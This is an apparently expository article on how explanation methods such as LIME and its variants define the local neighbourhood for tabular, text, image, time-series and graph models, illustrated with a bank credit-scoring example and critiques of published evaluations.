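Here Vₓ is a ball around x, the points z fill it uniformly, and Acc is a measure of accuracy, in this case the AUC. The AUC is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other, so a surrogate that guesses at random scores 0.5. The radius of the ball is given as a share of the distance from x to the furthest row of the dataset. On the crescents, LIME scored worse in small balls than in large ones, which is the reverse of what one would want from a local explanation.

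They then trained random forests on the crescents and four real datasets and averaged the score over the test points. The radius was 0.05 for the real datasets. Their text gives a radius of 0.2 for the crescents, but their table caption gives 0.05 for every dataset.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Samples around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
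| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the credit data, tuning the kernel closes only 0.03 of the 0.18 gap between LIME and the boundary method. On the crescents data, which has two columns, a narrower kernel nearly closed the gap. This fits the arithmetic of the previous section, since with so few columns a sampler that covers the whole dataset still puts plenty of points near x.

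The score is measured around x rather than x_border, which is a fairer test of the boundary method than scoring it on its own samples. But the AUC is undefined when every point in the ball belongs to one class, which happens whenever the boundary is further from x than the radius. Laugel and colleagues list such radii among their unresolved problems. The table is therefore weak evidence about applicants far from the cut-off, for whom moving the samples makes the biggest difference. The AUC also depends only on how the surrogate ranks the points, so it would be the same if all the surrogate's coefficients were ten times too small.

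A more serious gap is that Laugel and colleagues didn't test a surrogate that samples directly around x, as GLIME later did. Both versions of LIME in the table draw their samples from the whole dataset, so some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, could come from having enough samples nearby rather than from centring them on the boundary.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025), short for Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation, surrounds the boundary more tightly. It uses adversarial attacks, algorithms that search for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's answer. The method starts from 150 noisy copies of x, each within 0.2 of x. From each copy, an attack finds a nearby point A that the model puts in another class. A second attack, starting from A, finds a point A′ back in the original class. A and A′ lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. The method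 then fits a logistic regression to the 150 pairs and uses it as the surrogate.

Khadka and colleagues tested this on 18 neural networks, three for each of six datasets. With their best attack, ABLE's mean R² was 0.906, against 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. These figures aren't comparable, because they scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE had to match the model within 0.2 of x, while LIME had to match it across most of the dataset. A surrogate that has learnt only from class labels, at points beside the boundary, also has no obvious reason to reproduce the model's probabilities so well elsewhere.

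Three of the four attacks they tried need the model's gradients, which a bank that rents its model doesn't have. The query-only one had a mean R² of 0.831. They also measured stability as the overlap between the five most important features before and after adding a little noise to x. The query-only version scored 0.901 for stability, no better than GLIME's 0.903. Finding the boundary also takes extra queries.

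Attacks change an input in small steps, so they have the same problem with categorical columns as the local samplers. Khadka and colleagues convert every column to numbers before the attack, for instance by assigning an integer to each category. They report that three of the six datasets consist entirely of categorical columns. If a loan's purpose is coded as 2 for "car" and 3 for "holiday", an attack could stop at 2.4, and the surrogate would learn from an applicant whose loan purpose matches no category.

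Boundary methods make the explanation depend on the cut-off as well as on the model. If the bank lowers the highest risk it accepts from 12% to 10%, the boundary moves, and the same applicant with the same score may get different reasons. That is reasonable if she asked why the bank refused her, but not if she asked how the model arrived at her score. A slight change in her application can also change the explanation if x lies midway between two stretches of boundary, because it can decide which one the search finds first.

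### From real data

All the samplers so far generate artificial applicants. The bank could instead run its past applications through the black box and fit the surrogate to those that resemble x. This avoids fitting the surrogate to impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in her current job.

DLIME sorts the training data into clusters, uses the nearest neighbours of x to pick one, and fits a linear model to the rows in it. Nothing in this procedure is random, so repeating it gives the same explanation. Tan and colleagues object that the result may be a poor local approximation. This is plausible, because the clusters depend only on how similar the rows are, and the model being explained may behave differently in different parts of a cluster.

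MAPLE (2018) also takes the model's behaviour into account. It trains a random forest to predict the model's outputs and weights each training row by how often the forest puts it in the same leaf as x. Two applicants then count as close if they agree on the columns that affect the score, even if they differ on everything else. LIMIS trains a separate model to choose which training rows are used to fit the surrogate for each x.

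These methods do worst where the data are sparse, and with many columns the data are sparse nearly everywhere. Suppose the bank has 30,000 past applications with twenty independent columns, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Take an applicant who is exactly average in every column and so has as many neighbours as anyone can have. The expected number of past applicants within a distance r of her is

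30,000 · P(χ²₂₀ < r²)

where χ²₂₀ stands for the sum of twenty squared standard normal values. This reaches 1 at r ≈ 1.96, so even her nearest neighbour is likely to be about two standard deviations away. Real columns are correlated, which brings people closer together, but an unusual applicant would have much less company than this one. Her explanation would have to rest on very few people or on people unlike her. The analyst can't fix this by drawing more samples, as she could with an invented neighbourhood.

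Real data also preserve correlations that an analyst might prefer to break, such as the one between income and credit limit. An invented applicant with a high income and a low limit would help break that correlation, but nobody has checked the model's output on applicants like that.

A compromise is to learn the distribution of the real data and draw new rows from it. Knab and colleagues list several methods that do this, including GMM-LIME, which fits a mixture of normal distributions, and MeLIME, which offers a choice of generators. CALIME infers causal relations between the columns from a reference dataset and generates samples that respect them. Of the four methods that Khadka and colleagues compared with their own, CALIME had the highest mean R², 0.612, but by far the lowest stability, 0.435 against 0.878 for LIME. A generator can supply any number of samples, but in sparse regions it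 has had little data to learn from, so its samples there are mostly guesswork.

### Surrogates that can bend

The analyst can keep a larger region and fit a nonlinear surrogate instead of shrinking or moving the region until a linear one fits.

Shrestha and colleagues combine LEMON's sampler with splines. Their surrogate is a sum of hinge functions, max(0, z − t) and max(0, t − z), each zero on one side of a point t and a straight line on the other. Adding hinges can approximate a curve with connected straight pieces, and products of hinges can represent interactions between columns.

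They compared this with LIME and LEMON on five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, measuring the root mean squared error on 50,000 fresh points around x. On average the splines had an error 64.8% below LIME's and 32% below LEMON's, although LEMON did better than the splines in two of the 90 comparisons. Part of the margin over LIME came from the choice of test points, which were drawn from the same distribution that LEMON and the splines had sampled, while LIME had sampled from a different one. A line fitted by least squares to the test distribution is already, apart from noise, the best line by this measure.

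The comparison with LEMON is fairer because the two methods use the same sampler and differ only in the shape of the surrogate. For a random forest on credit data, the splines covered a neighbourhood five times as wide as LEMON's with hardly any loss of accuracy. Their error was 0.049 at a width of 0.5, while LEMON's was 0.045 at a width of 0.1. For a neural network on the same data, the splines reduced the error by only 4 to 8% at widths of 0.5 and above.

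A spline is harder to interpret than a line. Shrestha and colleagues treat the coefficient of each hinge as its contribution and aggregate the contributions of all the hinges that involve a feature. But 3·max(0, z − t) − 3·max(0, t − z), for example, is a straight line with slope 3, while its coefficients add up to 0 and their sizes add up to 6. The applicant can't learn from either total what a little more income would do. An analyst who uses splines should plot the fitted curve for each column or report its slope at x, instead of reporting the coefficients.

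In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fit an ordinary decision tree to the samples and rewrite it as a small neural network, replacing the jump at each split's threshold t with a smooth switch, tanh(γ(z − t)). They then adjust the thresholds and leaf values by gradient descent to match the black box more closely.

On seven of eight datasets, the softened tree had a higher R² than a linear surrogate. The biggest improvement was on house prices in California, from 0.297 to 0.960, but an ordinary tree already reached 0.890 there. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate was clearly better, with 0.865 against 0.713. So a more flexible surrogate doesn't always score higher, even on R², which doesn't measure readability.

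On all eight datasets, explanations from repeated runs of the method were less similar to each other than those from repeated runs with a linear surrogate, though usually only slightly. On images of digits, the average similarity was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the extra variation raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only an analyst who ran the method many times and had a sound way to pick the best run.

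They also claim that people can still read the softened tree by following a path from root to leaf. This is doubtful at the setting they used, γ = 1. An input half a unit above a threshold sets the switch to 0.46, whereas an ordinary split would give 1, so the input goes partly down both branches. The rule read from a single path therefore only approximates the surrogate.

### How far to trust the comparisons

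Nearly every paper on a variant of LIME reports that its variant is better than LIME. Knab and colleagues found no code for about half of the methods they surveyed, so other researchers can't easily check those results or include the methods in their own tests. Many papers compare the new variant only with standard LIME. Those that include an earlier variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME, which have public code. Knab and colleagues also complain that researchers choose measures that confirm their claimed contributions.

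Some of the work above fits this description. Gaudel and colleagues compared their method only with LIME, and Laugel and colleagues only with LIME at two kernel widths, though in 2018 there were few variants to choose from. Khadka and colleagues made a broader comparison than usual, with four rival methods, as did Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, who added several variants to their two baselines. But adding rivals doesn't make a comparison fair if each method determines the region in which it is scored. Since LIME's default sampler covers the whole dataset, almost any method that samples close to x will beat it on a test close to x. There is therefore good support for the claim that LIME's defaults are a poor choice for local questions, but the ranking of the alternatives is not well supported.

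There is even less evidence from people. Tan and colleagues asked ten participants to rate explanations of an image classifier from 1 to 5. When the classifier was right, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. When it was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against LIME's 2.33. The larger gap for errors is encouraging. However, an explanation can match people's intuition without matching the model, and participants had no way to tell which of the two their ratings reflected.

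None of these papers settles whether sampling around the boundary is better than sampling around x when the resulting surrogates are scored on the same region. The bank's analyst can test this for her own model by choosing the region before she fits anything, drawing a few hundred fresh test points from it, and scoring every candidate surrogate on those points. The choice of region should depend on what the applicant wants to know. It should be a small region around x if the applicant asked about small changes to her application, and it should include applications on both sides of the cut-off if she asked what kept her from being approved.

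## Setting the neighbourhood for text, images, sequences and graphs

The samplers that draw around x rely on two properties of tabular data: values can change by small amounts, and rows with similar numbers usually describe similar people. Text, images, time series and graphs each lack at least one of these properties. The bank's analyst can create a nearly identical applicant by adding a pound to the real applicant's income. In text, however, "I have missed a payment" and "I have never missed a payment" differ by one word but mean opposite things, and no sentence lies halfway between them.

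### How Euclidean distance fails

Software replaces each word in a sentence with a number before a model processes it. If "payment" is word 4,017 in the vocabulary, adding a half gives word 4,017.5, which doesn't exist. Many models then convert each word into a long list of numbers that can change by small amounts, but a point between two words usually doesn't correspond to a word either. Molecules have stricter rules. Chemistry software often represents them as graphs, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links. An analyst can't remove half a bond, and removing a whole atom may break the molecule.

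The values in a time series can change by small amounts, but Euclidean distance is often a poor measure of how similar two series are. Suppose a heart monitor records a flat line with one spike of height 1. If the spike arrives one time step later, the new series differs from the original at two points, so the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41. If the spike disappears, only one point differs and the distance is 1. Euclidean distance therefore treats a skipped beat as a smaller change than a beat that comes a fraction of a second late. Images have the same problem, since shifting a photograph of fine stripes by a few pixels can change nearly every pixel.

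LIME gets round this for text and images by measuring distance on the string of ones and zeros that records which parts a sample keeps. With the cosine distance that Ribeiro and colleagues suggest for text, a sample that lacks k of the d words is at a distance of

D = 1 − √(1 − k/d)

from the original. This depends only on how many words are missing. In a six-word sentence, deleting "never" and deleting "a" both give a distance of about 0.09.

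In their 2018 paper on self-explaining networks, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that locality should depend on how the concepts in the explanation vary, because the explanation is linear in those concepts and not in the raw input. If h(x) lists the concepts present in x and θ(x) their coefficients, they require

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

for some constant L, so that the coefficients change little when the concepts do. It's a sensible principle, but they only apply it to inputs within a raw distance δ of x₀. The raw distance thus still decides which inputs count as neighbours.

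### One comment and three neighbourhoods

Suppose the bank's form has a comments box, where the applicant wrote "I have never missed a payment", and the bank scores the comment with a text model. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model follows a made-up rule. A comment that mentions missing or skipping something gets a risk of 0.60, but this drops to 0.25 if "rarely" qualifies the mention and to 0.20 if "never" does. Any other comment gets 0.30.

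The analyst can make variations of the comment by deleting words, as LIME does, or by replacing them with plausible alternatives.

| Words deleted | Risk | Words replaced | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have missed a payment | 0.60 | I have rarely missed a payment | 0.25 |
| I have never a payment | 0.30 | I have never skipped a payment | 0.20 |
| have never missed payment | 0.20 | We have never missed a payment | 0.20 |
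| I missed | 0.60 | I have never missed a deadline | 0.20 |
| never a | 0.30 | We have rarely skipped a payment | 0.25 |

Deleting words from a six-word comment gives 64 versions, counting the full comment and the empty one. If all 64 count equally, the least-squares coefficient of a word is the average risk with the word minus the average risk without it. For "missed", this is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. If the analyst uses only the full comment and the six versions that lack one word, each coefficient is the risk of the full comment minus the risk with only that word deleted. If she replaces words instead of deleting them, she can record whether each original word remains and fit a surrogate to many such sentences.

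| Neighbourhood | Coefficient of "never" | Coefficient of "missed" |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 deletions, equally weighted | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| The full comment and single deletions | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Plausible replacements | −0.05 | 0 |

The coefficient of "missed" changes sign between the first two rows, although the analyst deletes words in both. Half of the 64 versions lack "never", so "missed" reads as a confession in them. In the actual comment, "missed" is part of a denial, and removing it raises the risk. LIME's standard sampling is closer to the first row. If it draws the number of words to keep uniformly, the typical sample has lost about half its words, and only the kernel can reduce the influence of such samples.

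The replacement row instead shows how the score would have changed if the applicant had put the same thing in other words. It would hardly have changed, because "rarely" has almost the same effect as "never". This is true, but an applicant who read it could conclude that her denial had no effect on the score. The deletions show that it did, but they rely on the model's scores for strings such as "never a", which no applicant would write. Training does little to constrain the scores for such off-data inputs, which can leave the explanation undetermined. For a short comment like this one, single deletions seem the best choice, because most of them leave text that is still close to English. Whichever method the analyst uses, she should show some of the altered sentences with the explanation, since readers can't tell from the coefficients alone how she altered the text.

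Published methods use both kinds of variation. Knab and colleagues mention that some implementations replace a word with a placeholder such as "UNK", which preserves the length and order of the sentence. SS-LIME substitutes words of similar meaning. MeLIME can use word2vec, which places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Opposites often occur in similar contexts ("the film was good", "the film was bad"), so a nearby substitute can still reverse the sentence's meaning.

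Replacement is much easier when every combination of parts is valid. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), a survey of explanations for sequence models, describes the mutation maps of DeepBind, a network that predicts which proteins bind to a stretch of DNA or RNA. To make these maps, the researchers replaced elements of the sequence and compared each new prediction with the original. DNA has four letters, so a sequence of length n has 3n single-letter mutations. All of them are valid DNA sequences, so researchers can list them without training a generator.

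### Rewriting whole sentences

The 2017 method of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explains a machine translation by finding groups of input and output words that depend on each other.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola generate variations of a sentence with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a sentence into a normal distribution over lists of numbers, and the decoder turns a list of numbers back into a sentence. Training pushes the decoder to recover a sentence from any point that is likely under that sentence's distribution, so points close together tend to decode into similar sentences. Unlike raw text, this space allows small steps, and distance in it roughly follows meaning. To vary a sentence, they encode it, draw points around the result and decode each one. A scale α sets how far the draws spread. It plays the same role as the kernel width and is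 just as hard to choose. If α is very small, the decoder mostly returns the original sentence, and if it is large, the sentences have little to do with the original.

They then run each new sentence through the translator. For every word yⱼ of the original translation, they fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the word also appears in the new translation:

P(yⱼ appears in f(z)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θⱼ · z′))

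Here z is the new sentence, z′ records which of the original input words it still contains, and θⱼ holds one coefficient for each original word. If removing an input word tends to remove yⱼ from the translation, that word's coefficient is large.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola vary sentences such as "Students said they looked forward to his class", which could be translated into German as "Die Studenten sagten, sie freuten sich auf seinen Unterricht". Their method fits a regression for each of the nine German words, with a coefficient for each of the eight English words. The 72 coefficients are too many to read, so the method treats them as the strengths of links between the two sentences and divides the graph into groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. The division accounts for the uncertainty of each coefficient, so a link that only seems strong because of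 a few odd samples has less influence. Ideally, it would group "looked forward to" with "freuten sich auf". No single English word in that phrase corresponds to a single German one, so a list of word pairs would be misleading.

The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it can explain a person's outputs as well as a model's. *Sequential Interpretability* reproduces the explanations for three translators: Microsoft's Azure service, a neural translation system and a human.

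Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the grouped words as causally related, which is partly justified because they change the input themselves and observe what happens. But the autoencoder rewrites several words at once. If "students" and "class" usually disappear together, the regression can't separate their effects on the translation. Synonyms are also a problem. When the decoder changes "class" to "lesson" and the translation still contains "Unterricht", the regression estimates a weaker link between "class" and "Unterricht".

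The explanation also depends on the autoencoder's training data. An autoencoder trained on news articles may produce poor variations of a loan comment. The generated sentences are easy to inspect, though, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola print a sample in an appendix.

Chatbots also take and return text, so they raise the same problem on a larger scale. The analyst has to decide whether to vary words, sentences or whole documents in the prompt. Deleting one word from a ten-page prompt may change nothing, while deleting a document may change the entire answer. Checking which words of the original answer reappear works fairly well for translations, because most sentences have only a few good renderings, but less well for a chatbot, which can give the same advice in entirely different words.

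### Patches of an image

For an image, the analyst has to choose both the patches and what to put in their place. LIME usually replaces a patch with a flat colour, and Knab and colleagues give the mean pixel intensity as an example. Every coefficient depends on this replacement, even though it looks neutral.

Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of the patches' brightness, with weight aᵢ on patch i. Let xᵢ be the patch's original brightness and rᵢ the brightness of its replacement. Switching the patch on changes the output by aᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), whatever the other patches do. Without a penalty, the surrogate's coefficient is therefore

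βᵢ = aᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

for any kernel width. Suppose that aᵢ = 1 and xᵢ = 0.6. If the analyst paints the patch black, its coefficient is 0.6. If she uses a mid-grey of 0.5, the coefficient is 0.1, and if she uses the mean of a bright image, say 0.8, it is −0.2. The patch counts for the class in the first two explanations and against it in the third. If the patch already has the replacement colour, painting over it changes nothing and the coefficient is zero for any model, linear or not. An explanation that uses grey can never show that a model relies on a plain grey road.

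SLICE, one of the variants in the survey by Knab and colleagues, blurs the patches instead of painting over them. Blurring keeps a patch's average colour but removes its detail, so the coefficient shows whether the detail mattered. This makes blurring more useful than painting for a model that recognises animals by their fur, but less useful for one that relies on their colour.

The choice of patches affects what the explanation can show. LIME's superpixels group pixels of similar colour and often divide an object into meaningless pieces. DSEG-LIME uses Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects, and arranges the segments in a hierarchy, so the user can ask about a whole animal or only its head. People probably find such segments easier to understand, but the black box may have learned from something that doesn't follow the outlines of objects, such as a texture that runs across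 several of them. MPS-LIME keeps LIME's superpixels but samples groups of neighbouring ones, so its images contain fewer scattered fragments.

Deletion works better for audio. audioLIME separates a recording into sources, such as piano, vocals and drums, and switches these on and off. A song still sounds like music without its drums, so these deletions produce inputs that people might play to the model.

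### Segments of a time series

Unlike a word in a text, a single measurement in a time series rarely means much by itself. In *LIMESegment*, Sivill and Flach (2022) answer three questions for time series classifiers: which representation of a series is meaningful, how to change a series realistically, and what counts as its local neighbourhood. They report better results than earlier adaptations of LIME. Lecture slides from the University of Würzburg describe their features as homogeneous segments, found by locating the points where the behaviour of the series changes. According to Knab and colleagues, Sivill and Flach also found that the background used to replace a segment strongly affects LIME's performance.

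Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021), in *TS-MULE*, study segmentation in more detail, for models that forecast a series. The simplest option is to cut the input into windows of equal length, but a fixed window can split a meaningful pattern in two. They therefore compare it with several others:

- Exponential windows grow longer towards the most recent points, with lengths of about 1, 3, 7, 20 and so on.
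- The "slopes" method measures how far each short stretch of the series is from the most similar stretch elsewhere in it. Where this distance changes sharply, something unusual begins or ends, and the method cuts there.
- Two "bins" methods use the same distances but group stretches whose distances are similar.
- SAX divides the range of values into bands and gives each band a letter. A run of the same letter is one segment, so a series that reads aaabbaccc has four.

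To test an explanation, Schlegel and colleagues replace the points it ranks as important and measure how much the forecasts change. They compare this with the effect of replacing random points:

score = |relative change in error, important points| / |relative change in error, random points|

A score above 1 means the explanation did better than chance. For a recurrent neural network that forecasts motorway traffic from 72 past points, with zeros as the replacement, the score was 0.62 for exponential windows, 2.68 and 7.38 for the two bins methods, 7.34 for SAX and 9.29 for slopes. With the same model and data, the choice of segments determined whether the explanation was worse than random or much better. On air-quality data with only 24 past points, equal windows worked well.

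The exponential windows probably failed because of their size. The last window covers about 41 of the 72 points, so more than half the input, including all the most recent traffic, shares one coefficient. Schlegel and colleagues present the long final window as an advantage because it puts more weight on recent points, but it also prevents the explanation from distinguishing the last hour from the day before.

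The scores can mislead because the formula uses absolute values, so an explanation scores equally well whether replacing its "important" points makes the forecasts worse or better. The score also becomes very large when random replacements have little effect. Finally, the network may never have seen a stretch of zeros in the middle of rush hour, in which case the test partly measures how it responds to unrealistic input.

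Schlegel and colleagues describe alternatives to zeros, including the mean, random noise, straight lines and segments from other series. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* instead trains a generative model to fill the gap with values that fit the data. It then searches for the smallest set of segments that is critical to the classification, and the sets it found were smaller than those of existing methods. This suggests that unrealistic replacements make some segments look important when they aren't, though a smaller set isn't necessarily more accurate. Recent work still explains forecasts by altering part of a series and observing how the forecast changes. *PAX-TS* (2025) does this at several levels of detail.

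### Neighbours that the data supply

An analyst can avoid many of these choices if the data already say which inputs belong together. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling*, define the neighbours of a point in a series as the points just before and after it:

B(xₜ) = {xₜ₋ε, …, xₜ₊ε}

Lee and colleagues measure the radius ε in time steps. Each input to their forecasting models is the whole series up to some moment, so its neighbours are the same series cut off a little earlier or later. These inputs differ in length, which rules out a simple Euclidean distance, but their order in time is obvious. Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to train models that agree with their surrogates, but an analyst could use the same neighbourhood for a model that someone else has trained.

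Two experiments by Lee and colleagues show how much the radius matters. In one, the model predicted four daily prices of a stock for the next seven days, and the radius ε was six days. A window of six days on either side covers the entire forecast from any of the seven days, so every day had the same neighbours and got the same surrogate. The average change in coefficients from one day to the next was therefore 0.000, with or without the special training. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the window size makes this number meaningless. Each surrogate also had 29 coefficients (one for each of four prices on seven past days, plus a constant) to fit to seven points.

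In the other experiment, the model predicted vibrations of machine bearings 20 steps ahead, and ε was 9, so the windows at the start and end of the forecast had no points in common. For the model without special training, the coefficients changed by an average of 0.073 from one step to the next. This number and the zero in the stock experiment come from different data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the window, but the zero follows from the window alone.

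In *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019) varied the radius ε on the bearing data, using models trained to agree with their surrogates. As ε grew, the surrogates matched the model less closely at the point of interest, but their coefficients changed less over time. Lee and colleagues advise choosing between faithfulness and smoothness according to the application. However, part of the smoothness comes from the overlap between windows. With ε = 9, two consecutive windows normally contain 19 points each and share 18, so their surrogates would be similar for almost any model, and this similarity isn't evidence that the model itself behaves consistently.

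A neighbourhood can also contain too few points. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear surrogate with d coefficients needs at least d + 1 points, and a decision tree of depth k needs at least 2ᵏ + 1. With fewer, the surrogate can reproduce the model's outputs exactly, whatever they are, so a perfect fit is uninformative. The bearing surrogates had nine coefficients for each output, so the ten points available at either end of the forecast were just enough.

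For molecules, the 2019 paper uses chemical similarity. The black box is a neural network that reads the graph of atoms and bonds and predicts twelve kinds of toxicity. The surrogate is a decision tree whose splits ask whether a molecule contains a particular substructure. Lee and colleagues find related molecules with matched molecular pair analysis, which links molecules that differ by one small, well-defined change. They keep those whose Tanimoto similarity to the original is above 0.6:

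T(A, B) = (substructures in both A and B) / (substructures in A or B or both)

Two molecules with 40 substructures each count as neighbours if they share 31, which gives a similarity of 31/49 ≈ 0.63, but not if they share 30, which gives exactly 0.6. All the samples are complete molecules, which deleting atoms could not guarantee.

But the analyst can't ask for more neighbours when a molecule has few. Only about 60% of the molecules had neighbourhoods with more than two members. For the other 40%, even a tree with a single split can fit perfectly. Among the larger neighbourhoods, the median size was 59, for which Lee and colleagues allowed a depth of 5. A tree that deep can have up to 32 leaves, which would average fewer than two molecules each. For the network without special training, they show a tree in which each split separated just one molecule from the rest, so a chemist would learn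 very little from it.

The measured fit in Lee and colleagues' study depended on where they evaluated the surrogate trees. They used a version of the AUC based on whether the surrogate ranks pairs of molecules in the same order as the model. For the ordinary network, the score was 0.922 when they evaluated each tree only at the molecule it was meant to explain and compared the results across the test set. The score was 0.735 within the neighbourhoods, where the trees are supposed to describe the model's behaviour. The neighbourhood score is the relevant one for an analyst who wants to know what would happen if a chemist altered the molecule slightly.

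In other graphs, the input to explain is a single node. Suppose the bank has a model that scores accounts for fraud, using a graph that links two accounts if money has passed between them. GraphLIME, as Knab and colleagues describe it, samples from the account's N-hop neighbourhood, which contains the nodes within N links of it. It then fits its surrogate with HSIC Lasso, a variant of the Lasso that can also detect non-linear dependence. The samples are real accounts, so the surrogate is never fitted to the model's output on an impossible one.

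The neighbourhood can only grow in large jumps, though. If every account has ten links and none of the paths meet, one hop reaches 10 other accounts, two hops reach 100 and three reach 910. Real networks also contain hubs, such as an electricity company. Two customers who pay the same company are two hops apart, so a two-hop neighbourhood could include nearly everyone in the city. Linked accounts aren't necessarily similar either, since an employer and its employees are neighbours in this graph but have very different accounts. The analyst could restrict the neighbourhood to accounts of the same type or leave out the hubs, but she would then be choosing what "near" means instead of taking the definition from the graph, as intended.

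Researchers have given text, images, sequences and graphs much less attention than tables. A 2025 survey by Knab and colleagues lists 21 variants of LIME specifically for tabular data, six each for images and time series, two for text and only one, GraphLIME, for graphs.

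## When the surrogate's coefficients have no unique answer

Even in a well-chosen neighbourhood, an explanation may not be identifiable. To state this exactly, let S be the set of inputs on which the bank's analyst knows the output of f, let F be the set of models that f might be, and let E(h) be the set of explanations that count as correct for a model h. The explanations she can't rule out are then

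C(S) = { e : e ∈ E(h) for some h ∈ F with h(z) = f(z) for every z in S }

and the explanation is identifiable from S if C(S) has exactly one member.

C(S) can have several members for three reasons. The samples may be too few or too alike to determine the surrogate, so E(h) contains many surrogates with the same error. The real data may not determine f on inputs that never occur, so models with different explanations agree on all the data. Or E(f) may contain several explanations even when S covers every possible input, because more than one meets the definition of a correct explanation. Differences between repeated runs do not imply that C(S) has several members, since they can occur even when the ideal answer is unique. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates these differences from disagreements between models and between methods.

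### Samples that don't determine the surrogate

A linear surrogate can be written as g(z) = β·z, where one entry of z is always 1 so that its coefficient is the constant term. If a nonzero vector v satisfies v·z = 0 for every sample, the analyst can add any multiple of v to β without changing g on any sample. For example, if income and credit limit (both scaled) are equal in every sample, v can have a 1 for income, a −1 for credit limit and zeros elsewhere, so she can shift any amount of weight between their coefficients. If no such v exists, least squares has exactly one solution.

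The minimum neighbourhood sizes in the 2019 paper by Lee and colleagues concern a related question, when a surrogate can fail to fit. They are d + 1 points for a linear surrogate with d coefficients, including the constant, and 2ᵏ + 1 for a tree of depth k. Lee and colleagues call a neighbourhood size m effective for a family G if, for every model outside G, there is some set of m inputs on which no member of G matches the model perfectly. A linear surrogate can usually fit d points exactly, so it usually takes one more point for the fit to fail. A tree of depth k has up to 2ᵏ leaves and can give each point its own leaf until there are more points than leaves.

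The bank has twenty columns, so a linear surrogate has 21 coefficients:

- With fewer than 21 samples, infinitely many surrogates fit equally well, usually perfectly.
- With 21 samples and no v of the kind above, exactly one surrogate matches the model perfectly, however complicated the model is.
- From 22 samples on, the surrogate can fail, so a small error starts to mean something.

The surrogate's coefficients can therefore be unique even when its fit has not been tested. The counts are also only minimums, because the definition requires just one set of inputs that the surrogate fails to fit, and it may still fit other sets of the same size perfectly.

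Trees stay ambiguous for longer. If the sampled incomes jump from £30,000 to £34,000, every threshold in between splits the samples the same way. If credit limit ranks the samples in the same order as income, a tree can split on either with the same error. The applicant could then hear that her income was below £31,000 or that her credit limit was below some other figure.

LIME's default of 5,000 samples is far above 21, but most of them may have almost no weight. The effective sample size, (Σπₓ(z))² / Σπₓ(z)², is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry about as much information. In the earlier example, with ten standard normal columns, an input two standard deviations from the centre and a kernel width of 0.5, it is about 7, and the surrogate has 11 coefficients. The least-squares solution is still unique because every sample has some weight, but it depends mostly on a handful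 of them.

Columns that nearly move together cause a milder version of the problem. For two columns with correlation ρ, the variance of each coefficient is larger than it would be for uncorrelated columns by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

When two columns have correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated coefficient is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.3 at ρ = 0.5, 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.99, an analyst would need about 250,000 queries to match the precision that 5,000 would give her with uncorrelated columns.

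The variance here comes from misfit, the part of f that no linear function can capture. The black box always returns the same score for the same application, so there is no measurement noise. If f is exactly linear in the neighbourhood, the regression recovers its coefficients at any correlation short of 1. The factor of 50 multiplies the effect of the misfit, and a forest leaves plenty of misfit.

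The sum of the two coefficients is much more stable. At ρ = 0.99, its variance is about half what it would be if the columns were uncorrelated. The analyst can therefore estimate the combined weight of income and credit limit with some confidence, even when she cannot tell how to divide it between them.

### Two columns that are always equal

Suppose now that the bank has always set credit limits by income, so that z₁ = z₂ for every applicant it has ever had. Consider three models that it might be using:

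- model A returns 2z₁
- model B returns z₁ + z₂
- model C returns 3z₁ − z₂

For an applicant with z₁ = z₂ = 1, all three models return 2. They agree on every other real applicant too, and any pair of coefficients that add up to 2 fits all three perfectly. A sampler that draws the columns independently will produce applicants such as (1, 0), for whom the models return 2, 1 and 3, so one query of this kind is enough to tell them apart.

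| How the analyst fits the surrogate | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants, no penalty | any pair adding up to 2 | any pair adding up to 2 | any pair adding up to 2 |
| Real applicants, small ridge penalty | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Real applicants, small Lasso penalty | one of many pairs, often (2, 0) | the same | the same |
| Independent samples, no penalty | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |

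The entries for the two penalties are approximate because each penalty also shrinks the total slightly. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squares, which is smallest at (1, 1) among pairs that add up to 2. The Lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which is 2 for every pair from (2, 0) to (0, 2), including (1, 1). It rules out (3, −1), whose absolute values add up to 4, but does not favour any of the others. Software that updates one coefficient at a time, starting from zero, gives all the weight to whichever column it updates first, so the applicant's explanation could depend on the order of the columns in the bank's spreadsheet.

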